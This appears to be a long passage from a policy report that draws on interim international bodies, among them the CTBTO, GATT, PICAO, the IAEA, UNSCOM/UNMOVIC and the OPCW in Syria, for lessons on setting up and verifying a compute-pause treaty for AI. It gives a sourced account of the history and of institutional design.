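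Members are also paying later. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84 percent of that year's dues, compared with roughly 94 percent a year earlier, leaving about $22 million unpaid. The CTBTO's payment list for that date shows that 104 states had paid in full and another 20, including the United States, had paid in part. The US share is a little over a fifth of the budget, so the United States probably accounts for most of the unpaid amount.

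By 23 August 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026), 95 states had paid that year's dues in full and 27 in part. About 65 had paid nothing, including the United States. The hold-outs varied, with Egypt and Israel having paid in full and China and Russia in part. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports the EU's concern about the frozen budget. A separate EU statement, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, asks the secretariat to share any contingency plans in case the dues stay unpaid.

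The commission does have a penalty for late payers, which its chemical counterpart lacked. A member that hasn't paid in full within 365 days of the bill loses its vote. The United States lost its vote in May 2007, when it owed $38 million, according to The Washington Times (2007). Officials in Vienna warned that they could not finish the network without the money and that other countries might stop paying too. Losing a vote is a mild punishment because the government can still read the data, and the penalty doesn't fund station repairs.

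### Did the commission save the ban or make it easier not to ratify?

One reason to think the commission saved the ban is that more than 2,000 nuclear explosions took place between 1945 and 1996, and fewer than a dozen have since. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed, carried out every confirmed test since the treaty opened for signature. Without the commission, the United States and a few other governments would still have had their own seismic data on North Korea, but everyone else would have had to trust their account.

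The treaty deserves only part of the credit for the record. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing before it existed, and countries that want to test are unlikely to sign a ban. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* describes all signatories as bound to respect the treaty's central purpose, as Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires. But President Trump's first administration announced that it would not ask the Senate to reconsider the treaty, and a lawyer could argue that this released the United States from that obligation.

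The opposing view is that the commission gives hold-outs most of what they would get by ratifying. They attend the meetings, vote, receive the data and can place their nationals on the staff. Ratifying would add the right to ask for inspections elsewhere, but they would have to accept inspections at home. In June 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna expressed "strong support" for the treaty in *Iran Statment before 66th CTBTO PrepCom* (2026), although Iran has not ratified it and could help bring it into force by doing so.

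The dates do not support the idea that this comfort caused the failure. Of the 35 ratifications from listed states that still stand, 26 came by the end of 1999, when the secretariat was under three years old and had hardly any finished stations. India had rejected the treaty before the commission existed. The Senate rejected it in 1999 partly because senators doubted that cheating could be detected. The network later made undetected cheating much less likely for all but the smallest explosions. If the commission had been closed in 2000 to put pressure on governments, it is hard to see which of the nine would have ratified.

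The argument is stronger for later years. Indonesia was the last listed state to ratify, in February 2012. The network was mostly built by then, and governments have since had little reason to put political effort into a treaty whose most visible part already works. So the provisional stage probably didn't stop the treaty from entering into force, but it has made it easy for governments to accept that the treaty is not in force.

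Such a failure would be more dangerous under a compute cap. The test ban has not weakened during the wait for it to enter into force, because a nuclear explosion is the same thing in 2026 as it was in 1996. A compute cap that nobody could lower would loosen as algorithms improved, by a factor of 243 in five years on the estimate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use.

### The trade organisation that never opened

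A similar arrangement in trade ended differently. In March 1948, at a conference in Havana, more than 50 governments agreed on a charter for an International Trade Organization and set up an interim commission to prepare for it. Some of them had already signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a shorter deal to cut tariffs, which they applied provisionally until the charter was ready.

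The charter did not require ratification by any particular country, and after the first year any 20 would have been enough. But the United States dominated world trade, and other governments waited to see what it would do. Australia made its acceptance conditional on the United States and Britain joining. In December 1950 the Truman administration gave up trying to get the charter through Congress, and the other governments abandoned it.

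GATT had no staff of its own, so the interim commission supplied them. Eric Wyndham White, the British official who ran the commission's secretariat, also ran GATT's, and the countries in GATT repaid the cost. On paper, GATT's officials worked for the Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization until the World Trade Organization opened in 1995, although governments had abandoned the International Trade Organization more than four decades earlier.

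GATT is an encouraging precedent for interim staff, who were hired for one agreement and proved useful to another. Governments used GATT to negotiate large tariff cuts. But its provisional terms lasted as well. Countries had promised to apply much of GATT only as far as their existing laws allowed. This concession made sense for a wait of a year or two, but it exempted some of those laws for decades. American officials, for instance, could put duties on subsidised imports without showing the harm to domestic producers that GATT normally required, and Congress did not begin to change this until 1979. Similarly, if negotiators exempted military data centres from a compute pause for the first year to get it started, they might be unable to remove the exemption later.

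### If particular states must ratify

Long lists are risky even when every country on them is well disposed. Suppose each listed state has a 95 percent chance of ratifying within ten years, and that they decide independently. The chance that all 44 do so is

$$0.95^{44} \approx 0.10,$$

while for a list of two it is about 0.90. Real governments watch each other, which can help or hurt. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes an expert who expects China to ratify the test ban if the United States does, and Pakistan is unlikely to move before India. A single refusal can therefore hold up several countries, and each of them can truthfully blame another.

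A compute-pause treaty would probably require the United States and China to ratify it before it took effect. The Havana charter suggests that other governments would wait for those two even without such a rule. It is harder to decide whether to require the same of countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea. Doing so would keep the pause from starting without countries that make chips or chipmaking machines, but it would also let each of their parliaments block the treaty. Negotiators could instead use trade terms to encourage most such countries to join. The chemical weapons convention restricted trade in listed chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries' chemical companies a reason to lobby for joining. The test ban imposes no comparable penalty on non-parties.

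Dropping the list would not have solved the test ban's problems either. If the ban had required ratification by any 65 states, as the chemical weapons treaty did, it would have been in force for more than twenty years. Russia would have been a state party, open to inspection and unable simply to revoke its ratification, though it could still have withdrawn with six months' notice. China would not have been a party, so nobody could have demanded an inspection at Lop Nur.

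The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, also set demanding conditions for entry into force. But any state that had ratified the treaty could waive those conditions for itself, so the treaty took effect among the states that did so without waiting for the rest. By 1969 enough states had waived the conditions to set up the treaty's agency. Argentina did not join until 1994, and Cuba did not join until 2002.

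The test ban has no such waiver. States that have ratified it hold a conference about every two years on how to bring it into force sooner, and the fourteenth met in 2025, but they can't relax the conditions for entry into force. If a compute-pause treaty had a waiver, a refusal by Washington or Beijing would still prevent a real pause, but the other governments could elect a council and inspect one another's data centres under binding rules. An inspectorate would then already be at work if the hold-out later decided to join.

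## Two organisations that started quickly: civil aviation and atomic energy

Two older organisations avoided the test ban's long wait. Governments signed the founding texts for civil aviation in December 1944 and for atomic energy in October 1956, and each permanent body opened within two and a half years. The aviation negotiators wrote a second, smaller treaty that governments could join quickly. The atomic negotiators set up their preparatory commission in an annex that took effect on the first day of signing, months before the treaty itself. Both methods worked, but the atomic agency opened without any system for checking reactors and carried out its first inspection in 1962.

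### A smaller treaty for the waiting period

Delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to write rules for international flying, and their conference founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). They expected parliaments to be slow to ratify the agreement, so one of the conference's four committees worked on an interim council. Ratification "might take as long as three years", according to ICAO's introduction to the proceedings.

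On 7 December the delegates adopted the main convention and the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation*, which created the Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO). Each text needed 26 governments to join, but joining the interim one was much easier. A government only had to notify the United States that it accepted, and it could declare that its delegate's signature counted as acceptance. The United States treated the interim text as an executive agreement, which did not need the Senate's consent. The Senate did not approve the main convention until July 1946, according to the American copy of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944). By then the United States had been a working member of PICAO for more than a year.

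The Interim Agreement took effect on 6 June 1945, six months after the conference. The convention took 28 months, until 4 April 1947.

A deadline probably sped up acceptance of the Interim Agreement. The Chicago conference had elected the first council itself, but a government that didn't accept the agreement within six months would lose its seat. HMSO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953) lists six council members that accepted shortly before the 7 June deadline: Brazil on 29 May, Britain on 31 May, Chile on 4 June, France on 5 June, and China and Colombia on 6 June. The end of the war in Europe in May may also have freed governments to deal with aviation. Because the council was elected in advance, it could meet without waiting for an assembly to choose it. MIRI's September draft doesn't provide for electing a council in advance.

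The Interim Agreement, unlike the resolutions behind the chemical weapons and test-ban commissions, was a treaty in force, with duties for its members to carry out at home. Governments had to send the council their contracts on routes and landing rights, and make their international airlines file traffic reports, costs and financial statements. A compute-pause treaty could copy this by pairing the main text with a short interim agreement on chip declarations, so that governments could start collecting the figures while their legislatures debated inspections.

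### What the provisional organisation could do

According to ICAO's *1945*, a page of the organisation's own history, a Canadian Preparatory Committee began work in late June 1945 with 25 interim staff on loan from the Canadian government, which also covered the committee's expenses. In seven weeks the committee drafted an agenda, staff rules, a budget and financial regulations. Albert Roper, who had long run an older and smaller air navigation commission, came to help, and the new council soon made him its secretary general. The council first met in a Montreal hotel on 15 August, ten weeks after the Interim Agreement took effect.

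Relying on one host government would be harder for a compute pause, because China and the United States would each distrust an office staffed by the other's officials. A third country could lend the administrators, though it might have few people who understand large data centres.

The Interim Council had up to 21 seats, and governments at first filled 20 and kept the last for the Soviet Union, which stayed away. In June 1946 PICAO's assembly voted 20 to 18 to stop waiting, and gave the seat to Ireland. The New Zealand Delegation's *Interim Assembly Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization* (1946) records that the United States, Canada and the South American republics wanted to fill the seat, while Britain, Australia, New Zealand and European countries mostly wanted to leave it open. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970, so the seat might otherwise have stayed empty for 24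 years. A compute treaty that reserves a seat for a hold-out should probably set a date after which another country can take it.

PICAO's powers were mostly advisory. It could study air traffic, collect data, and recommend standards for matters such as radio, weather reports, maps and pilots' licences. It could arbitrate a dispute only if every party asked, and its opinion was binding only if they had agreed to that beforehand. Members promised to apply its recommendations "as rapidly as possible", and the New Zealand Delegation saw widespread evidence that they were doing so.

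But aviation standards are easy to enforce because an airline gains nothing by secretly using the wrong radio procedure. A government could gain a great deal by secretly breaking a compute pause, so an advisory body's recommendations would do little to stop a forbidden training run, though the body could still settle number formats and declaration forms.

One of PICAO's voting rules would suit a pause better than the test-ban commission's rule, which gives full votes to governments that have never ratified. The Chicago conference also produced a separate agreement that let airlines fly over other countries and land to refuel. PICAO members that had not accepted this agreement could not vote on questions arising under it. Under a similar rule, a signatory that had not yet agreed to admit inspectors to its data centres could help to run the register of chips but could not vote on the inspection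 manual.

PICAO grew from 85 staff in January 1946 to 140 in June and 190 by the end of the year, according to ICAO's *1945-1946*. In the autumn of 1945, its technical groups began turning the drafts from Chicago into usable standards. PICAO also divided the world into regions and held meetings on each. The North Atlantic was urgent because the wartime military services that supported flights there were shrinking fast.

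The provisional aviation organisation failed to settle the question that mattered most to airlines, which was who could carry paying passengers between which countries. The Chicago conference had not agreed on this, and the Interim Agreement passed it to a committee. After nine months the committee had a draft that New Zealand thought close to acceptable. Then Britain and the United States announced a deal they had negotiated in Bermuda, and the American delegation refused to accept any international body with mandatory powers over routes. Governments still settle most of these rights in bilateral deals. The extra time had helped governments resolve technical questions but not conflicting interests, much as it did later in the chemical weapons commission. A separate deal between the United States and China could similarly undo a wider draft agreement on compute.

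### The handover in 1947

Only eight signatories had ratified the convention by the time PICAO's assembly met in May 1946, according to ICAO. This was partly because governments disagreed about when to ratify. Britain, New Zealand and several European countries still belonged to a 1919 aviation convention. They feared that the new treaty might take effect before they could leave the old one, and that they would miss the election of the first permanent council. They proposed that everyone ratify on the same day, but the United States wanted each government to ratify as soon as it could.

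The assembly's resolution combined the two positions by urging members to ratify quickly and asking them to deposit their ratifications together on 1 March 1947. Britain deposited its ratification that day, and the convention took effect five weeks later. A common date could be useful for a compute pause, since neither the United States nor China will want to be bound first. The two governments could finish their domestic procedures separately and then deposit their ratifications in the same hour.

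PICAO also had a time limit, which the test-ban commission lacks. The Interim Agreement allowed it three years at most, so it would have expired in June 1948 even if the convention had stalled. PICAO actually ended 14 months before that deadline.

The terms for the transfer from PICAO to the permanent organisation were short. PICAO's records and property passed to the new body when the convention took effect. The convention made the Interim Council responsible for calling the first permanent assembly, and let PICAO's last assembly choose the headquarters. Delegates picked Montreal in June 1946 with 27 votes, against nine for Paris and four for Geneva. Some doubted that they had the right to choose, since nobody could be sure that this assembly, which turned out to be PICAO's only one, would be its last.

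These clauses did not cover staff contracts or debts, but keeping the same people made up for much of this. At its first meeting, on 28 May 1947, the permanent council elected PICAO's president, Edward Warner, as its own president and reappointed Roper.

The Interim Agreement also left a gap in its drafting. Read literally, it ended the provisional period on 4 April 1947, but the Interim Council held its last session from 29 April to 7 May, and its successor didn't exist until the end of May. Nobody seems to have minded, but such a gap would matter in a compute pause, because a company that received an order during it could argue that the body that issued the order had expired.

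### An annex that took effect at once

The Statute of the IAEA (1956) took effect in two stages. Its annex, which created a Preparatory Commission, took effect on 26 October 1956, the day the Statute opened for signature. The rest needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and took effect only nine months later, on 29 July 1957.

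The three-of-five rule gave weight to the leading nuclear countries without giving any one of them a veto. A compute treaty needs both the United States and China, so it could not apply such a rule to them. But negotiators could apply it to the next group, for instance by requiring some of the main chip-making countries to ratify without requiring any particular one.

The annex named 12 of the commission's 18 members: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Portugal, South Africa, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The conference that adopted the Statute chose the other six: Argentina, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Peru (IAEA Preparatory Commission, *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1957). Eighty-one countries had approved the Statute, so most had no seat, whereas every signatory had one in the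 chemical weapons commission. The atomic energy commission approved its main report unanimously. It could also borrow from the UN instead of billing its members, leaving the future agency to repay the loan.

To prepare for the first meetings, it had to propose a budget, a first programme and a staff plan, recommend a headquarters, draft agreements with the host government and the UN, and designate 13 of the 23 members of the first Board of Governors, the agency's executive council. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* says the staff worked seven days a week until the small hours. They could copy much of the administrative work from UN bodies, including staff rules and the scale of contributions. The programme was the hardest part to prepare because no organisation had done such work before.

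The agency's General Conference opened in Vienna on 1 October 1957, less than a year after the commission began, and immediately faced a procedural problem that officials had not foreseen. The Board had to submit the budget to the conference, but the Board could not exist until the conference had elected its remaining members. The officials held a short regular session to elect the members, let the Board meet and approve the papers, and then reopened the conference as a special session.

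The choice of a director general was more contentious. Many delegations had understood that a scientist from a neutral country would get the post. The United States insisted on Sterling Cole, an American congressman, and the Soviet delegation put its disagreement on record without forcing a vote. The chemical weapons commission avoided a similar dispute in 1993 by agreeing at the start on how to share the top posts.

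### Nothing to inspect

The agency's checks on nuclear material, called safeguards, are meant to show that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium from peaceful use to weapons. The Statute gave the agency authority to run them, but the IAEA Preparatory Commission recommended only that it "study and develop appropriate methods and policies" in the first year. The staff plan had about 370 posts, with 12 in a safeguards division and six in an inspection unit, compared with 95 in language and conference services.

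The commission was cautious for political reasons. Western governments, the Soviet Union and several leading developing countries disagreed about what inspectors should be able to see, so nobody could predict how much work there would be. The Statute also limited safeguards to materials and projects that came through the agency, and to whatever else governments chose to submit. Its drafters had expected uranium to be scarce and countries to get it through the agency. By 1957 uranium was plentiful, and buyers could get it directly from the United States under American inspection. Fischer wrote in *Looking back* that the agency "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". He had worked for the Preparatory Commission and later became a senior official of the agency, so he had no obvious reason to belittle it.

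Others took over the work in the meantime. In 1958 the United States agreed to support a large nuclear power programme in the six countries of Euratom, a new Western European atomic community, and to let Euratom do its own inspections. Cole sent angry telegrams to Washington, without success. The American government mainly wanted a strong and united Western Europe, but Fischer notes that Euratom also had a working safeguards system and the IAEA had none. The deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to help the IAEA, the hope of a check on West Germany.

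A compute agency that was slow to start inspecting could lose its role in the same way. The United States and its allies might begin to audit one another's data centres and see little need for outside inspectors. China would then have no more reason to support the agency than the Soviet Union had in 1958.

In June 1958 India, with Soviet backing, proposed that the IAEA delay setting up a safeguards division. The Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. Canada and Japan then forced the issue by asking the IAEA to safeguard a Japanese research reactor for which Canada was supplying uranium. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the Board approved special rules for that one reactor. Repeating such a debate for each shipment would clearly have been unworkable, so the staff drafted general rules within a few months.

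The Board approved the first general system on 31 January 1961 (IAEA, *The Agency's Safeguards*, 1961). It covered small research facilities and reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat, which left out most power stations. Rules for inspectors followed in June, after 18 months of discussion. A government could reject any inspector, would normally get at least a week's notice, and could choose the inspectors' route into the country. In a data centre, a week would be enough to stop a forbidden run and move the results elsewhere.

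The Board also decided that every inspector must be a full-time official of the agency, which ruled out people on loan from governments. If a compute agency adopted the same rule, its interim staff could prepare inspections but would have to become full-time officials of the agency before carrying them out.

The first inspection took place in Norway in 1962, when inspectors checked the design of a small research reactor. The system then grew in steps:

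| When the Board approved it | What it added |
|---|---|
| January 1961 | Small research facilities and reactors under 100 megawatts of heat |
| February 1964 | Reactors of any size |
| 1966 | Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel |
| 1968 | Plants that make reactor fuel |
| 1971 | A model agreement covering all peaceful nuclear material in a country |

The Soviet position changed in June 1963, when the Soviet delegate told a startled Board that his government had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Fischer attributes the change mainly to Soviet worry about West Germany's growing nuclear programme, and partly to better relations with Washington and the break with China. The rules then passed almost without opposition.

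American trade policy mattered too. The United States began to insist on IAEA inspection in its new and amended supply agreements, except with Euratom. Nearly all its partners objected, because they preferred American inspectors they knew to international officials who might come from hostile countries. The partners gave way because they needed the fuel. Governments that export AI chips could use the same leverage. They could first inspect their customers' data centres themselves, and later sell more chips only to customers that admit the international agency's inspectors.

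### Most of the inspection work came from another treaty

By mid-1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 82 reactors and other plants. But a government could put one reactor under inspection and run another beside it without inspection, openly or secretly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, formally closed this gap. Every member without nuclear weapons had to place all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, and governments that had already joined had to start negotiating an agreement with the IAEA within 180 days.

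A committee open to every IAEA member worked out the model terms in about eight months, between June 1970 and March 1971. The first system had taken years and covered far less, but this time the two superpowers agreed, the members had a treaty that set dates, and the agency had nearly a decade of practice. The new duties largely replaced the older arrangements, and at the end of 1995 the reactor-by-reactor system still applied in only five countries.

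Even so, inspection on this scale did not begin everywhere at once. Japan and the Euratom countries without nuclear weapons refused to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty until they knew exactly what inspectors would do. At first, Euratom wanted the IAEA only to spot-check Euratom's own inspectors. The IAEA refused, and the two eventually agreed to inspect side by side.

### Why founding the agency was not enough

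The IAEA took roughly five years to send out its first inspectors, while the chemical weapons organisation took about five weeks. Training explains part of the difference, since the IAEA held its first inspector course only in 1969, seven years after its first inspection. The treaties explain more of it. Every party to the chemical weapons convention had to admit inspectors from the start, under procedures in the treaty's annexes, whereas a country could belong to the IAEA and vote on its budget without ever admitting inspectors, however many the agency hired.

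For a compute pause, the important date is when governments must start letting inspectors into data centres under agreed procedures. The agency's headquarters may open years earlier or later. Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA need to specify both dates.

Governments need not settle everything about inspections before they found an agency. Because the IAEA started early, it already had a staff, a Board and tested procedures when they were needed for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But an agency that can't yet do its main job finds other work. In 1958 the Board met six or seven times, often for bitter week-long sessions on matters such as who should represent China, while the staff turned to technical aid and the medical and farming uses of radioactive materials. The staff's work was useful and probably kept the agency going. A compute agency could similarly turn to holding conferences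 on the benefits of AI, and its members might come to prefer these to inspections.

Voluntary trials would be a better use of the time. The United States offered the IAEA four of its own reactors so that inspectors could test their methods on plants of different designs. Governments on both sides of a pause could offer a few data centres for the same purpose, before anyone had a duty to open the rest. The case of the Japanese reactor suggests that even one data centre would help, because a board that receives a request about a particular building has to decide questions it could otherwise postpone.

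## Inspections started within weeks: Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013

The IAEA took five years to send its first inspectors, but in May 1991 it had a team in Iraq six weeks after the UN Security Council asked for one. In Syria in 2013, OPCW inspectors arrived 17 days after the government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq is the better test of interim staff because governments lent nearly all the people who inspected its chemical, biological and missile sites, although this reliance on lent staff also helped to destroy the body that ran those inspections.

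### A commission without staff or a budget

Iraq had just lost the Gulf War when the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire on 3 April. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It had 15 days to declare what it owned. The Secretary-General had 45 days to plan a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with everything except the nuclear sites, which went to the IAEA. The resolution then allowed only 45 more days to set up the commission, inspect the sites and take possession of the weapons. Other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until the council agreed that Iraq had complied.

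No parliament had to ratify any of this, because the council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state in response to a threat to peace. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April. An exchange of letters gave UNSCOM's staff legal rights and immunities in Iraq from 14 May, just as inspections were starting.

UNSCOM's 21 commissioners were technical experts and diplomats, led by Rolf Ekeus of Sweden. They gave advice, and some also went on inspections. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, reports that governments lent almost all the headquarters staff and inspectors and kept paying their salaries. Governments also supplied vehicles, helicopters, laboratory work and most of the equipment. Chief inspectors had three days of training in Bahrain before a mission, and everyone else learned on the job.

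This was possible because many governments sent their best specialists, who already knew how weapons plants worked, unlike most of the OPCW's first trainees. UNSCOM also stayed small. A United Nations report from December 1993 listed 35 staff in New York, 23 in Bahrain and 77 in Baghdad.

### What the first inspectors found

UNSCOM began its first chemical weapons inspection on 9 June and its first missile inspection on 30 June. In late June, inspectors tried to intercept vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The UN later seized the equipment and had it destroyed. In September, IAEA inspectors found a large collection of papers on Iraq's nuclear weapons work. Iraq would not let them leave with the papers, so they stayed in a car park for four days until the Security Council threatened enforcement, according to a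 United Nations chronology.

By December the inspectors had watched Iraq destroy 62 ballistic missiles, 33 missile warheads and 18 fixed launch pads, as Ekeus (1991) reported in *Letter dated 4 December 1991 from the Executive Chairman*. The captured papers and site visits had revealed a well-funded nuclear weapons programme. At Al Muthanna, the main chemical weapons site, the inspectors' count largely matched Iraq's declaration. Most of the nerve agent there had decayed to less than 10 percent purity, which affected how to destroy it safely.

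Iraq generally cooperated at the sites it had declared and obstructed inspectors at sites they chose. Some of that obstruction may have had nothing to do with weapons. In November 1991, UNSCOM teams made short-notice visits to about 13 undeclared sites and reported no chemical or biological weapons work at any of them. Inspectors under a compute pause would face the same uncertainty whenever a government refused them entry to a building it had not declared.

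Starting inspections quickly did little to uncover what Iraq had hidden. In April 1991 Iraq said it had no biological weapons programme. It did not admit to having an offensive one until July 1995, and it admitted putting biological agents into weapons only after the general who had run its weapons programmes fled to Jordan that August. UNSCOM had put most of its early effort into missiles and chemical weapons, where it could show results.

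Iraq also destroyed many weapons secretly in the summer of 1991, while the first inspections were under way. In March 1992 it declared 89 more missiles and said it had already destroyed most of them. Without witnesses or reliable records, inspectors could never confirm the numbers, and suspicion lasted for a decade as a result. An interim compute office should therefore tell governments from the first day not to scrap chips unless an outside observer is present. Otherwise, a government that destroyed 10,000 chips in good faith could spend years trying to prove it had not hidden them.

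### Living on loans

Most people at the UN expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year, but it worked in Iraq until December 1998. It began without an approved budget, and Ekeus spent much of his time asking governments for money. A gift of $1 million from Kuwait and another from Saudi Arabia kept it going in late 1991. Frozen Iraqi assets matched some of the donations. UNSCOM had no steady income until 1996, when it began to receive 0.8 percent of the revenue from a new programme of supervised Iraqi oil sales.

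As the years passed, governments also tended to lend less experienced people, and UNSCOM could not always get the same inspector back for a second visit. New arrivals spent much of their time learning the history of a site. The filing system suffered because people believed the work would be short, and staff lost some documents. If a compute office were expected to last six months, its staff would be tempted to neglect filing too, but the records from the first count of chips would be the baseline for every later one.

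UNSCOM also depended on governments for intelligence. Its member states supplied satellite pictures and experts to interpret them, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours. Some of this dependence was unavoidable, since commercial satellites could not yet produce such detailed pictures. But it meant UNSCOM often had to trust what a government told it about where to look.

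### The spying allegations

Ekeus had noticed the danger early, and in 1991 he made American team leaders stop reporting their findings directly to Washington. Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM was a cover for espionage, and in November 1997 it ordered the commission's American staff to leave. Iraq had its own reasons to make this complaint, since inspectors waiting to enter a site that September had filmed people burning files there.

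American newspapers then gave the complaint much more weight. On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services and to help choose targets for the previous month's bombing. The American government confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept coded Iraqi radio traffic, but said UNSCOM had asked for it, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The government gave UNSCOM the intercepts that concerned banned weapons and kept the rest.

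Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, denied that his staff were spies or had helped spies (RFE/RL, *Iraq*, 1999). A spokesman for Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said the UN had "only rumours", but that the charges, if true, would damage disarmament work in Iraq and elsewhere (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999).

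A more serious report followed in March. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first its staff drove out to collect the tapes. From 1996 the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the stations to pick up ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. The United States had not told Ekeus or Butler. American officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control but went ahead because they thought discovery unlikely.

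The account relies on documents and anonymous American officials, and it remains disputed. Ekeus doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but would not discuss whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). Ekeus later became more critical, and BBC News reported in 2002 that he had accused the United States of using inspections to seek information on Iraq's security services and Saddam Hussein's whereabouts.

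UNSCOM could not have disproved the story about the antennas, even if it was wrong. It had not built the relays and did not employ the people who maintained them. Its director of operations, an American air force colonel, had clashed with the chief engineer over how little the engineer would tell him.

Cameras inside data centres would raise the same suspicion, because a camera's network connection could carry much more than pictures of chips. As a precaution, inspectors could bring several identical cameras and let the host choose one to take apart before they install another. They would also need a way to check that the host had not tampered with the installed camera.

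### A replacement employed by the UN

Iraq did not let UNSCOM back after American and British air strikes in December 1998. In March 1999, a review panel under the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, recommended that inspections continue, but with UN employees wherever possible (Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the recommendation was partly the inspectors' own view. In December 1999, the Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

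Its organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published the following April, made the staff UN employees. Article 100 of the UN Charter therefore barred them from taking instructions from any government. The chairman could accept experts provided free of charge only in special circumstances. Governments could still supply intelligence, but the flow had to be "one-way only", through a single office. That office could tell a government what kind of information would be useful. This was sensible, but a well-informed government could learn something from the requests.

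| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the staff | Mostly the lending governments | The UN |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors | Several weeks for all inspectors |
| Equipment | Mostly from governments | Mostly its own |
| Satellite pictures | From governments | Mainly commercial, with some from governments |
| First inspection | Within two months | After more than two years |

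The last row is not a fair measure of how long it takes to recruit independent staff, because Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until late 2002 and the commission used the delay to write procedures and train people. It hired a core staff first and kept a roster of specialists to put on UN contracts when needed. The roster eventually reached 350 experts from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*. About a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff moved to UNMOVIC, so the new body could be independent and still keep some of what the old one had learned.

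UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, more than six a day. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and its chairman, Hans Blix, asked for months more. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March, and their own search later found no stockpiles either. Independent staff made the inspections harder to dismiss as an American operation, but UNMOVIC had no power to delay the invasion until the inspections were finished.

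The cheapest way for an interim compute office to improve on UNSCOM would be to pay borrowed experts' salaries itself and forbid them to report to their home governments. Experts would still have old loyalties, and one who expects to return to a ministry in a year has reason to keep its goodwill. But a secret report to the ministry would at least be a clear breach of contract.

### Syria, September 2013

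On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Syria was one of the few countries that had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its ally Russia proposed that Syria join and give up its chemical arsenal.

On 12 September Syria told the UN that it intended to apply the convention provisionally. Two days later it deposited its accession, the document a state uses to join a treaty it has not signed. The same day, the United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on a plan to eliminate the weapons by mid-2014. On 19 September Syria gave the OPCW a first list of its chemicals, munitions and sites.

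The convention would not bind Syria until 14 October, 30 days after its accession, and has no clause on provisional application. Syria still declared that it would apply the rules in the meantime. The UN, as depositary, passed the declaration to the other parties, and none objected. The OPCW's executive council took their silence into account in its decision of 27 September, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), and treated the convention as having immediate effect for Syria.

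The council had invited Syria to the meeting although it was not yet a party. It adopted the decision at 12:38 a.m. in The Hague, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chemical watchdog adopts Syrian disarmament plan*. It was still the evening of 27 September in New York, where the UN Security Council (2013) welcomed the decision in Resolution 2118 and made it binding on Syria. Syria would therefore have had to let the inspectors in even if it had withdrawn its offer to apply the convention early. The Security Council also threatened measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply, but imposing them would have required another resolution, which Russia could have vetoed.

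The OPCW's first team reached Damascus on 1 October. The inspectors had the right to enter any site in Syria, and any state party could name another site for them to visit. The director-general could decline such a request, but the council could not vote it down, although it can vote down an ordinary challenge inspection. The decision also let the secretariat rehire inspectors whose contracts had recently ended, so it could add staff quickly with little training. The council twice recorded that its exceptions for Syria set no precedent.

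### A joint mission and its deadlines

The OPCW had never worked in the middle of a civil war, so it shared the job with the UN. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Thirty-Third Meeting* (2013) describes how the UN would provide security, transport and contact with opposition groups, while the OPCW would keep control of decisions about verification. A special coordinator would report to the heads of both organisations, and the UN appointed Sigrid Kaag, a Dutch UN official, to the post in October. A compute body could use a similar split to get access to the UN's buildings and logistics without letting UN members vote on what to inspect.

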